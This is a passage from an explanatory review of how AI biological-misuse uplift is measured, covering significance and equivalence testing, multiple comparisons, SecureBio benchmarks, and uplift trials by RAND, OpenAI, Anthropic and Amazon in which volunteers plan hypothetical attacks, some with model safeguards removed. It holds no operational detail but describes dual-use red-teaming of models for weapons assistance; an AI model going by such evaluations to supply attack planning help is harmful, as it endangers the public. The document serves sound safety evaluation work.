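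A stricter significance level makes the exaggeration worse if the sample stays the same. At a level of 0.5%, the trial with 25 people per arm needs an observed difference of at least 32 points to reach significance, more than three times the true difference. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* describes the same problem in brain imaging, where stricter corrections reduce false alarms but increase the overestimation of effects that remain significant.

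The remedy is to report every trial with its interval, whether or not the result was significant, and to repeat surprising findings with new participants. A developer or journalist who collects only the significant results will overestimate the average U.

### How to show that uplift is small

The opposite mistake is to treat a result that isn't significant as evidence of safety. Suppose two of 25 people succeed without AI and five of 25 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 8% to 20%, a U of 2.5, but the difference is not significant. The 95% interval for the risk difference runs from about −7 to +31 points, so the data are consistent both with a model that makes people slightly worse at the task and with one that makes success at a hard task fairly common.

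*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its preliminary advice on uplift studies is that reports should make clear what a study does and does not have the power to show, and that researchers with small studies should take care not to overstate their conclusions.

To support a claim of safety, researchers first have to choose the smallest effect of concern, the smallest uplift that would change a decision. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large. The standard version, which Patra and Jha explain, runs two one-sided tests, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease. If each has a 5% error rate, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. (It is the 90% interval because each end leaves out 5%.)

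For misuse, usually only the upper bound matters, since a model that makes attackers worse is not the worry. If the smallest effect of concern is 5 percentage points, researchers could read some invented results like this:

| 90% interval for the risk difference | Reading |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 points | Any uplift is below the level of concern |
| +1 to +4 points | There is uplift, but below the level of concern |
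| +2 to +12 points | There is uplift, and it may or may not be large enough to matter |
| +7 to +15 points | There is uplift above the level of concern |
| −4 to +12 points | The trial has settled nothing |

An ordinary significance test would probably label both the first and last rows "not significant", though only the first is real evidence of safety. It would also count the second row against the developer, even though the data show that any uplift is too small to matter.

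Good evidence of safety requires many participants. If 10% of people succeed in both arms, ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 110 people per arm, and ruling out 5 points takes about 445. If only 1% succeed, ruling out a 1-point increase, which would double the success rate, takes about 1,200 per arm.

The smallest effect of concern therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. A developer who picks it afterwards can set it just above the top of the interval and claim that the model passed. Patra and Jha want researchers to justify the choice on practical grounds, such as the consequences of being wrong. Statistics cannot settle the policy question of whether developers should have to prove safety or critics should have to prove danger.

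### Testing many outcomes

The more outcomes a trial tests, the more likely it is to produce a false positive. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the model affects none of them, they will get one false positive on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it greatly reduces power. In the trial with 200 people per arm and success rates of 10% and 20%, power falls from 80% to about 41%. Restoring 80% power would take about 380 people per arm.

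A less strict method is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among reported findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values and giving each rank its own threshold. If five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni sets a threshold of 0.01 for each, so only the first is significant. Benjamini–Hochberg sets thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. The choice of method can therefore change the number of significant results, and critics of OpenAI's 2024 study of biological-threat research argued over this sort of choice.

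Researchers can avoid most of the multiple-testing problem by naming a primary endpoint in advance. They can still analyze other outcomes if they label those analyses exploratory.

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe on all of five outcomes does not need to correct for multiple tests. The model has to pass all five equivalence tests, so adding tests does not make a false claim of safety more likely. It does make a harmless model less likely to pass. If each test has 80% power and the outcomes are independent, a harmless model passes all five only 33% of the time.

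Checking the same outcome repeatedly as data come in is also multiple testing. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, looking 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced false positives in 37.6% of studies. A trial can safely include early looks if the plan sets a stricter threshold for them. With one look halfway through, for example, researchers might require a p-value below about 0.005 at that look and below about 0.048 at the end.

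### The dispute over error rates

Vaccaro and colleagues think studies of harmful uplift should "invert the usual priorities" of behavioural science, because missing a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They therefore want 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, for example a U of 5 or more, at a 5% significance level. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests and reports that give both the raw and the corrected p-values.

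*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early findings set precedents for the field and researchers make many choices that could bias a result. It allows less strict levels for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, rather than just significant or not.

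The sample-size formula shows roughly what each proposal would cost in people per arm:

| Success rates | 5% level, 80% power | 5% level, 95% power | 0.5% level, 80% power | 0.5% level, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% (U = 2) | 200 | 330 | 340 | 500 |
| 10% to 50% (U = 5) | 20 | 32 | 34 | 49 |
| 1% to 2% (U = 2) | 2,300 | 3,800 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 1% to 5% (U = 5) | 285 | 470 | 485 | 720 |

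Each of the two proposals increases the required sample size by about two thirds. *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023) likewise gives an increase of 70% for the stricter significance level. Adopting both proposals requires about two and a half times as many people as the usual standard.

The choice of effect size matters far more. With a baseline of 10%, a trial needs only 32 people per arm to meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for a U of 5. That trial would have about a 20% chance of detecting a model that doubled the success rate. The highest U in their table of published studies is 2.5. Most of the figures in that table come from scores rather than success rates, so the comparison is loose. Even so, a U of 5 looks far too high as a general smallest effect of concern. A developer who adopted it could run a small trial, detect no effect and claim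 to have met a demanding standard.

Their error rates also don't fully invert the usual priorities, as their argument requires. A 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss treat the two mistakes as equally bad. Inverting the priorities would mean accepting false alarms 20% of the time and misses 5% of the time. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, that would take about 215 people per arm, hardly more than the conventional design.

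Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed a significance threshold of 0.005 in 2018. According to *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), they found that psychology and experimental economics studies with p-values below 0.005 replicated about twice as often as those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Patra and Jha give another reason to distrust a p-value of 0.05. Under a standard calculation, a p-value of 0.05 means the data are at most about 2.5 times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. At 0.005, the limit is about 14 times.

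Crane (2017), in *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, argued that the proposal's benefits almost disappear once one accounts for p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one comes out significant. In a simulation of scientific publishing, *The world of research has gone berserk* (2018) found that combining the stricter significance level with a sample-size requirement made published results 30% more reliable but cut breakthrough discoveries by 85%. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) instead proposes dropping thresholds altogether and treating the p-value as one piece of evidence among many. Patra and Jha report that others want researchers to justify the significance level case by case, based on how serious each kind of error would be.

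That last position fits AI risk best. Researchers often cannot recruit more people, and with a fixed sample, a stricter significance level makes them miss more dangers. The trial with 200 people per arm would miss a doubling from 10% to 20% half the time at the 0.005 level, compared with a fifth of the time at the 0.05 level. The stricter level seems a bad choice when a trial's result decides whether a dangerous model gets extra safeguards. It is easier to defend when researchers are making a general claim about how AI affects people's abilities that others will build on.

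The two camps also have less reason to disagree when the claim being tested is that a model is safe. A false positive in an equivalence test means declaring a dangerous model safe, which is the mistake Vaccaro and colleagues fear most, whereas in an ordinary test it means declaring a harmless model dangerous. Requiring a threshold of 0.005 for each one-sided test would therefore make developers more careful. With success rates of 10% in both arms, a developer would need about 840 people per arm instead of 445 to rule out an increase of 5 points.

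## Question sets: the model alone, and novices with and without it

Measuring how much an AI model helps people requires their success rates with and without it, but much of the evidence on AI and biology includes only one of the two. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students who were not scientists spent an hour finding out whether chatbots could help somebody cause a pandemic. The students worked in three groups of three or four, and each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 and other chatbots. By the end of the hour, they had the names of four candidate pathogens and general guidance on how someone might obtain them.

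The exercise by Soice and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that chatbots would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. No group worked without a chatbot. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody knows which findings came from the chatbots. The evidence was what each group reported at the end of the hour, without detailed records. In one case, the chatbots also left out an important obstacle, and a non-scientist had little chance of noticing the omission.

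The paper describes its work as a qualitative classroom exercise and presents the results as a warning, but adding a fourth group with only a search engine would have taken very little effort and made the warning much more informative. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which came out the same month, called it an open question whether language models taught such topics better than search engines. It gave reasons to think they could, such as a model's ability to adapt an explanation to a beginner, but the classroom exercise could not test them.

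Red-teaming by experts has the same gap. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three PhDs with 36 years of laboratory experience between them questioned the model for about 22 hours. They judged that its tendency to give general answers probably made it less useful to novices, but that it might still help experienced people. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* even credits that model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, with "meaningful expert uplift". Nobody in either exercise did the same work without the model, so these are expert opinions about uplift rather than measurements.

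Expert opinion is still useful. The GPT-5.5 testers gave the model some samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. That study was unpublished, so the model could not have just repeated it. A fixed question set would not have revealed this. But experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they are poor stand-ins for novices.

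### Benchmarks and expert scores

SecureBio also writes some of the best-known question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment went wrong, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. The version SecureBio used to test GPT-5.5 had 322 questions, some with images. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. Three companion sets cover dangerous human pathogens, general molecular biology and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

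The scores below come from SecureBio for GPT-5.5 and from the *Beam Model Technical Report* for the experts and for 13 models with open weights:

| Question set | Experts | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 65% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 59% | 56% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 48% | 53% |

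The first two figures in the virology row cover only the 107 questions without images in a later edition, so they are not strictly comparable with the third. GPT-5.6 Sol did better again. SecureBio reports that it scored about 54% on the virology test, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Biology, and that it beat every human expert on all four sets.

The model's 52% would look like a bare pass without the experts' 21%, which shows that the questions are hard and that the model gives answers most specialists would not. This comparison makes it harder to dismiss the model's help as something any biologist could provide.

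But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. They often answered only the questions closest to their own field, and some answered very few. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on World-Class Biology except one, who had answered just two questions.

All-or-nothing scoring also widens the gap between the model and the experts. Suppose every question has six statements and each judgement is independent. If the experts judge about 78% of statements correctly and the model about 90%, the experts will get about 22% of questions right and the model about 52%. The model's score is then more than twice the experts', although it is only somewhat better at judging individual statements. Strict scoring is reasonable because one wrong choice can ruin an experiment, but readers should know how much of the gap it creates.

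SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3. A margin that small probably reflects how much the score varied when the model repeated the same test. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the questions somebody might have asked, the standard error could be almost 3 points, and repeating the test would not reduce it.

In newer tests, such as SecureBio's agentic tests, a model uses software tools to work through a task for up to a few hours, rather than only answering questions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks in one set. These tasks are closer to real work, but they cover only some of the steps needed to cause harm, and a design that passes an automated check may still fail in a laboratory.

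Scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. On one task, Beam averaged 28% per attempt but 52% when graders took the best of three. An expert who can spot the best attempt might reach the higher figure, while a novice who can't tell which is best would get something closer to the average.

### What a failure can rule out

A model's failure on a test can be more informative than its success. If a model can't solve the problems even when testers give it good prompts, suitable tools and several attempts, a novice probably won't get solutions out of it. But a model's success doesn't show that a novice could solve the problems with its help.

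Suppose 95% of models that give serious uplift would pass some test, and so would 70% of models that don't. Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely beforehand should put the chance of serious uplift at 58% after a pass and 14% after a failure. (The numbers are invented, but any test that most harmless models pass will behave like this.)

A model's failure on a test is evidence of inability only if the model tried to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its raw score there is almost no evidence of what it knows. SecureBio therefore tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and tested one variant of GPT-5.6 Sol that does not refuse. GPT-5.5 still sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer, so scoring every refusal as zero would have understated what it could do. Even when a model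 tries and fails, the failure is evidence only about the kind of help that the test covers.

The larger problem is that models now rarely fail these tests. All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert reference score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the lowest model score was 48%. When every model passes a test, its results can no longer be used to rule out risk from any of them. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard of scores, partly to detect when its tests reach this point.

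Beam scored highest of the 13 on that test, but its developer rated its effect on biological risk as "Limited". The rating is based partly on a comparison with similar open models, which score about the same, so it describes only how much risk one more release adds.

### What developers should disclose

A reader can use the asymmetry only if the report on a model explains how hard the testers tried. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has six parts:

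| Part | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and threat in question, an example question with a response, and any results that would rule the capability in or out |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how they were scored, quality checks, and how far graders agree or how an automated grader compares with others |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the best performance |
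| Model performance | Averages or maximums, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they were tested and how they scored, or why there were none and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and what would disprove it, forecasts of near-term performance, time allowed for review before release, and notable disagreements |

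The version number matters because scores for what seems to be the same model can differ. In SecureBio's testing, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on World-Class Biology. In a later SecureBio report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. A change in the model or in the testing setup could explain the difference. The test itself can also change. OpenAI turned one published multiple-choice test into open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new scores only if the company documents the change.

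Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it.

STREAM's most useful requirement is probably the one about ruling a capability in or out. A developer that can't name any result that would worry it has not really run a safety test. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a benchmark report could satisfy every line of the table without anyone having watched a novice use the model.

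### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the 2026 study by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, supplied that missing comparison. It gave novices questions from eight sets, including the four in the table of expert scores, and combined two designs:

- Ten people from backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with AI models and working without them.
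- Forty-seven people with a science or engineering background and some programming experience did long computer-based tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

People had 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Without AI, they could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. With AI, they could choose among several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could use an automated research tool.

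The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, so this wording overstates the effect. The effect is still large. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which gives an uplift ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points. From a base of 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of between 12% and 27%.

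The raw scores varied a lot from task to task:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| DNA design by computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The ratios are high partly because all-or-nothing scoring pushes the internet-only scores towards zero. Under the same six-statement assumption as before, the two virology scores correspond to judging roughly 61% and 81% of individual statements correctly, a ratio of only 1.3. The study also measured how many changes each answer needed to become correct. Answers from people with AI needed fewer changes on every multiple-answer set and at every checkpoint, so strict scoring affects the size of the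 result but not its direction.

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which people with AI did no better than people without it. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the model's advantage. If so, much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding and understanding the right source, as the discussion of counterfactual access would lead us to expect. The evidence is thin, though, because about 15 people did this task and the researchers accidentally left part of one question out of the instructions.

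Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The exception was molecular biology, where the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had at most half an hour for a question on which the novices could spend 90 minutes. A fairer reading is that a novice with AI and plenty of time can match an expert with less time and no AI.

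### Ten people, about 400 answers

Going by the study's allocation of questions, the first group of ten gave roughly 400 answers, or about 40 each. Answers from one person are not independent, because someone who searches badly will do so on all 40 questions. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If each person gives m answers, the variance of an average score is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

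1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 40 answers per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so 400 answers give about as much information as 82 independent ones.

The alternating design removes part of this problem. Each of the ten people worked both with and without AI, so a poor searcher lowers both averages and has little effect on the difference between them. But people may also benefit from AI by different amounts, and that variation doesn't cancel out. If uplift varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average uplift with ten people would extend at least 11 points on each side, even if each person answered a million questions. With 100 people, it would extend about 3 points on each side.

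The study used mixed models to compare what participants wrote in the two conditions. These models give each person and each question its own baseline and, where possible, let the effect of AI differ between people. When they failed to fit, the researchers either assumed the same effect for everyone or used simpler corrections for clustering, which tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only ten clusters. The study doesn't specify which model produced the 4.16, so readers can't tell whether its interval allows for people benefiting by different amounts.

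Some of the modelled results look fragile. One estimate is that AI made participants about 40 percentage points more likely to express feeling overwhelmed, yet the raw share who ever did so was 21% without AI and 10% with it. The study warns against comparing the raw shares, but such a large reversal after adjustment is a reason to doubt the estimate.

Another weakness is that participants alternated strictly between conditions instead of being assigned at random, so they could foresee which condition came next. They also knew which condition they were in and could stop a task if they had made no progress since the last half-hourly check. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a frustrating search. That could have lowered the internet-only scores.

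None of this is likely to fully explain a fourfold or fivefold gap. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 helped novices answer such questions, but it is far less certain how much they would help the average novice.

The finding on safeguards is weaker than it sounds. The study reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information. That figure comes from software that checked participants' notes for complaints about refusals and counted anyone who didn't mention refusals as having no difficulty.

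### When the model does better alone

On most of the sets, the best model alone beat novices using models. In molecular biology it scored 49%, against 25% for novices with AI, and on LAB-Bench it scored 61% against 42%. A novice who had pasted each molecular biology question into the right model and copied the answer would have scored nearly twice as high.

Part of the gap arises because the best model was identified in hindsight, and participants couldn't know in advance which one it was. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the average model scored 41%, the same as novices with AI. But participants also failed to use good answers they could have gotten from the models. Most said they had checked what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

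So this trial probably underestimates how much the same models could help someone who used them better. Uplift on such questions could grow as people gain practice, even if developers released nothing new.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many fields, novices with AI by contrast scored higher than the best model alone (28% against 21%). If that result is right, novices using a model can outperform it even when it does badly alone, so a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But a few participants found questions from this set posted in full online, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

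Copying has an advantage on these tests because the whole task fits in a text box, so a person can get full marks without understanding anything. Copying may also help with harmful work done entirely on a computer, but it helps less in a laboratory, where someone has to notice that a sample looks wrong before they can ask about it. Scale AI stresses that the study was entirely digital and that people would still have to turn the knowledge into action.

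When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake loses one mark on a question set but can waste weeks of work in a laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial found that AI had a much smaller effect than it had on question sets.

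## Trials in which people write attack plans

A question set tests one piece of knowledge at a time, whereas someone planning an attack must choose a method and work out every step. Several organisations have therefore asked volunteers to plan a hypothetical attack. The control group may use the internet, the treatment group may also use a language model, and experts score the plans, preferably without knowing who had the model. Anthropic, which has run several of these trials, compares its models with the internet because it is the most accessible alternative.

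Hardly any volunteer writes a plan that would work, so researchers score the plans instead of counting successes. The result therefore depends on experts' opinions of plans that nobody will ever try, and on how researchers combine those opinions into one number.

### RAND's twelve teams

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report on a trial with 15 teams of three people. The main comparison covered 12 of these teams. The researchers wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. One team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

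Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers took the geometric mean of the two scores, which is the square root of their product, and called it viability. This penalises lopsided plans, which seems right because an attack needs both kinds of feasibility. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3. One team with a model scored 4.50 on operations but 1.25 on biology, so its viability was 2.37.

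The experts scored the plans alone before meeting for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, then the expert who had given the highest, and everyone could then revise their scores. Discussion can catch a misreading, but it also makes the final scores less than independent. The sample size is 12, the number of plans, even though eight experts scored each one.

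| Group | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both model groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a model scored slightly lower on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Calculated from the individual teams' scores, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The data are therefore compatible with models raising the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, almost a quarter higher.

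Mouton and colleagues said that their sample could have detected a change of about one point, which overstates its sensitivity. One point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, and if the models had truly added one point, the trial would have missed it about half the time. For the usual 80% chance of detection, the true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only average. They also thought that ten times as many teams would make a difference of 0.22 points significant. Judging by their own figures, it would take about 16 times as many just to bring that difference to the edge of significance.

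The results of the other three teams showed that a team's score depends heavily on its members. Two of the teams had little experience of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of the 15, despite having a model. The other team, whose members knew a lot about language models, came first with 5.24. Its score may be somewhat inflated, because only four experts marked its plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by chat logs and interviews, the team did well because it read the academic literature carefully, with little help from the model. With differences this large between teams, a trial with four control teams was unlikely to detect a modest effect of AI.

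Model A also refused many requests, and its users often went back to the search engine. Because the trial tested models with their safeguards on, it was a fair test of what the public could get at the time, but it can't show how much the same models would have helped without safeguards.

Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities as assistants. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected to the even broader claim in RAND's publicity that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack. The trial had covered only planning. Near the end of the report, Mouton and colleagues give a better and more careful summary, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The results make a very large benefit from the models of 2023 unlikely, at least with safeguards on,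 but do not rule out a moderate one.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out the same month and describes a trial of 100 people working alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 to use the internet alone.

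Everyone did five tasks in a session of up to five hours, one task for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody's answers added up to a usable plan. A specialist from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second specialist confirmed the grades, and a language model checked them again. On the ten-point scales, people with GPT-4 scored higher by these amounts:

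| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI also measured how innovative the answers were, how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks, and saw no clear effect on any. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 for accuracy, but this was not significant either.

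The experts in the table gained more than the students, but they also used a different model. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the public version and spent a lot of time dealing with its refusals. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the experts' larger gain came from their knowledge and how much from their model. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

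Part of the gain in completeness scores may come from longer answers, because GPT-4 writes at length and people who search the web don't write down everything they find. Walsh also criticised the accuracy scores, because someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. A person with one early mistake could therefore score about the same as a person who knew nothing. OpenAI reasoned that a failure at a basic step would stop the attempt anyway. That makes sense for judging danger, but it discards information about how much people learned from the model, and a small trial produces little information to begin with.

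### The dispute over the correction

A footnote in OpenAI's report set off most of the argument. In it, the company acknowledges that the difference would have been statistically significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Critics took this to mean that the correction had turned a real effect into a null result.

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants give 50 possible comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each p-value had to fall below 0.1% instead of 5%. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the chance of detecting that difference falls to about 24%, and an 80% chance requires a difference of about 1.2 standard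 deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

Researchers who test every task and every measure have good reason to correct for multiple comparisons. But total accuracy is the most natural single summary of whether people did the tasks better, and a trial that had named it in advance as the primary endpoint would have needed no correction for it. OpenAI's report names no primary endpoint, so critics who pick out total accuracy afterwards may be choosing it because it was statistically significant, which is what corrections guard against. Neither side can settle this from the data, but naming the primary endpoint in a public plan before the trial would have prevented the dispute.

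OpenAI wrote in its summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but the data don't support "at most". If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.9 points for an uncorrected one-sided p-value of 5%, and from about 0.1 to 1.6 points for a p-value of 1%. In both cases the true gain could be 1.5 points, and OpenAI said that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. It did warn that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, when a false negative could do far more harm in a test of dangerous capabilities. It also read its results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts get information about biological threats.

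The critics were right that "not significant" described the result poorly. Removing the correction makes it more likely that GPT-4 helped people a little, but it adds no evidence about whether GPT-4 helped them enough to matter.

OpenAI kept the trial small partly because of cost and partly because each participant learns something about biological threats. The company wanted to expose as few people as possible, especially if other developers repeated the exercise. Larger trials would give narrower confidence intervals, but training hundreds of people across the field to think through attacks creates a risk too.

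### Anthropic's ratios

Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer to a full planning exercise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through the companies SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

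People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with the internet alone, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. A review table by Vaccaro and colleagues puts these ratios next to others from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models:

| System card and task | Model | Uplift ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acquisition plan | Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 | Yes |
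| Claude 4, acquisition plan | Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | No |
| Claude 4, acquisition plan | Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude 4, acquisition plan | Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology task | Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology task | Opus 4 | 1.82 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology task | Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | Not given |

In the middle rows, the result is significant for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4, which does not show that the two models differ. Readers may still conclude that only Opus 4 gives uplift, particularly since Anthropic released it under stricter safeguards.

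With groups of this size, the ratio of average scores is very uncertain. In an invented example with nine people per group, the control group averages 20% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the group with AI averages 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The ratio is 2.5, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.2. A developer that had set its threshold at a ratio of 3 could not tell from this trial whether the model had crossed it.

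Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next, although the model appears to have been the same. That gap is almost as large as the one between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and it could come from different participants or a different control group. The order of the models is stronger evidence than any single ratio, because newer or larger models had higher ratios within both of the trials that compared several models.

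Anthropic's more recent trials use people with more training. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that PhD-level biologists with a model earned 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. This difference of 27 percentage points was significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The ratio of the two scores is 1.7, the same as for Sonnet 4 a year earlier, but the models may still have improved between the trials. The participants and tasks were different, and a control group score of 0.37 limits the ratio to 2.7.

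### Amazon's larger trial

Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, was far larger than the other three. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports 527 usable "red teams", each apparently one person, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, though the group sizes it lists add up to 531. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course, and none had finished a degree in the field. They tested a model that Amazon had not yet released.

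Each scenario had three groups of roughly 45 people:

- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model in a six-hour session, then revised it with the model in a four-hour session on a second day.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and did not come back.
- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not come back.

This design gives two estimates. Generative uplift is how much better the treatment group's plans were than all the plans people wrote without the model. Revisionist uplift is how much the crossover group's plans improved between the first day and the second.

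At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and Amazon added another scorer whenever two scores were far apart. The scorers did not know who had used the model. Facilitators removed remarks that would have revealed this, and everyone wrote in the same first-person format, which should have made AI-written text harder to spot.

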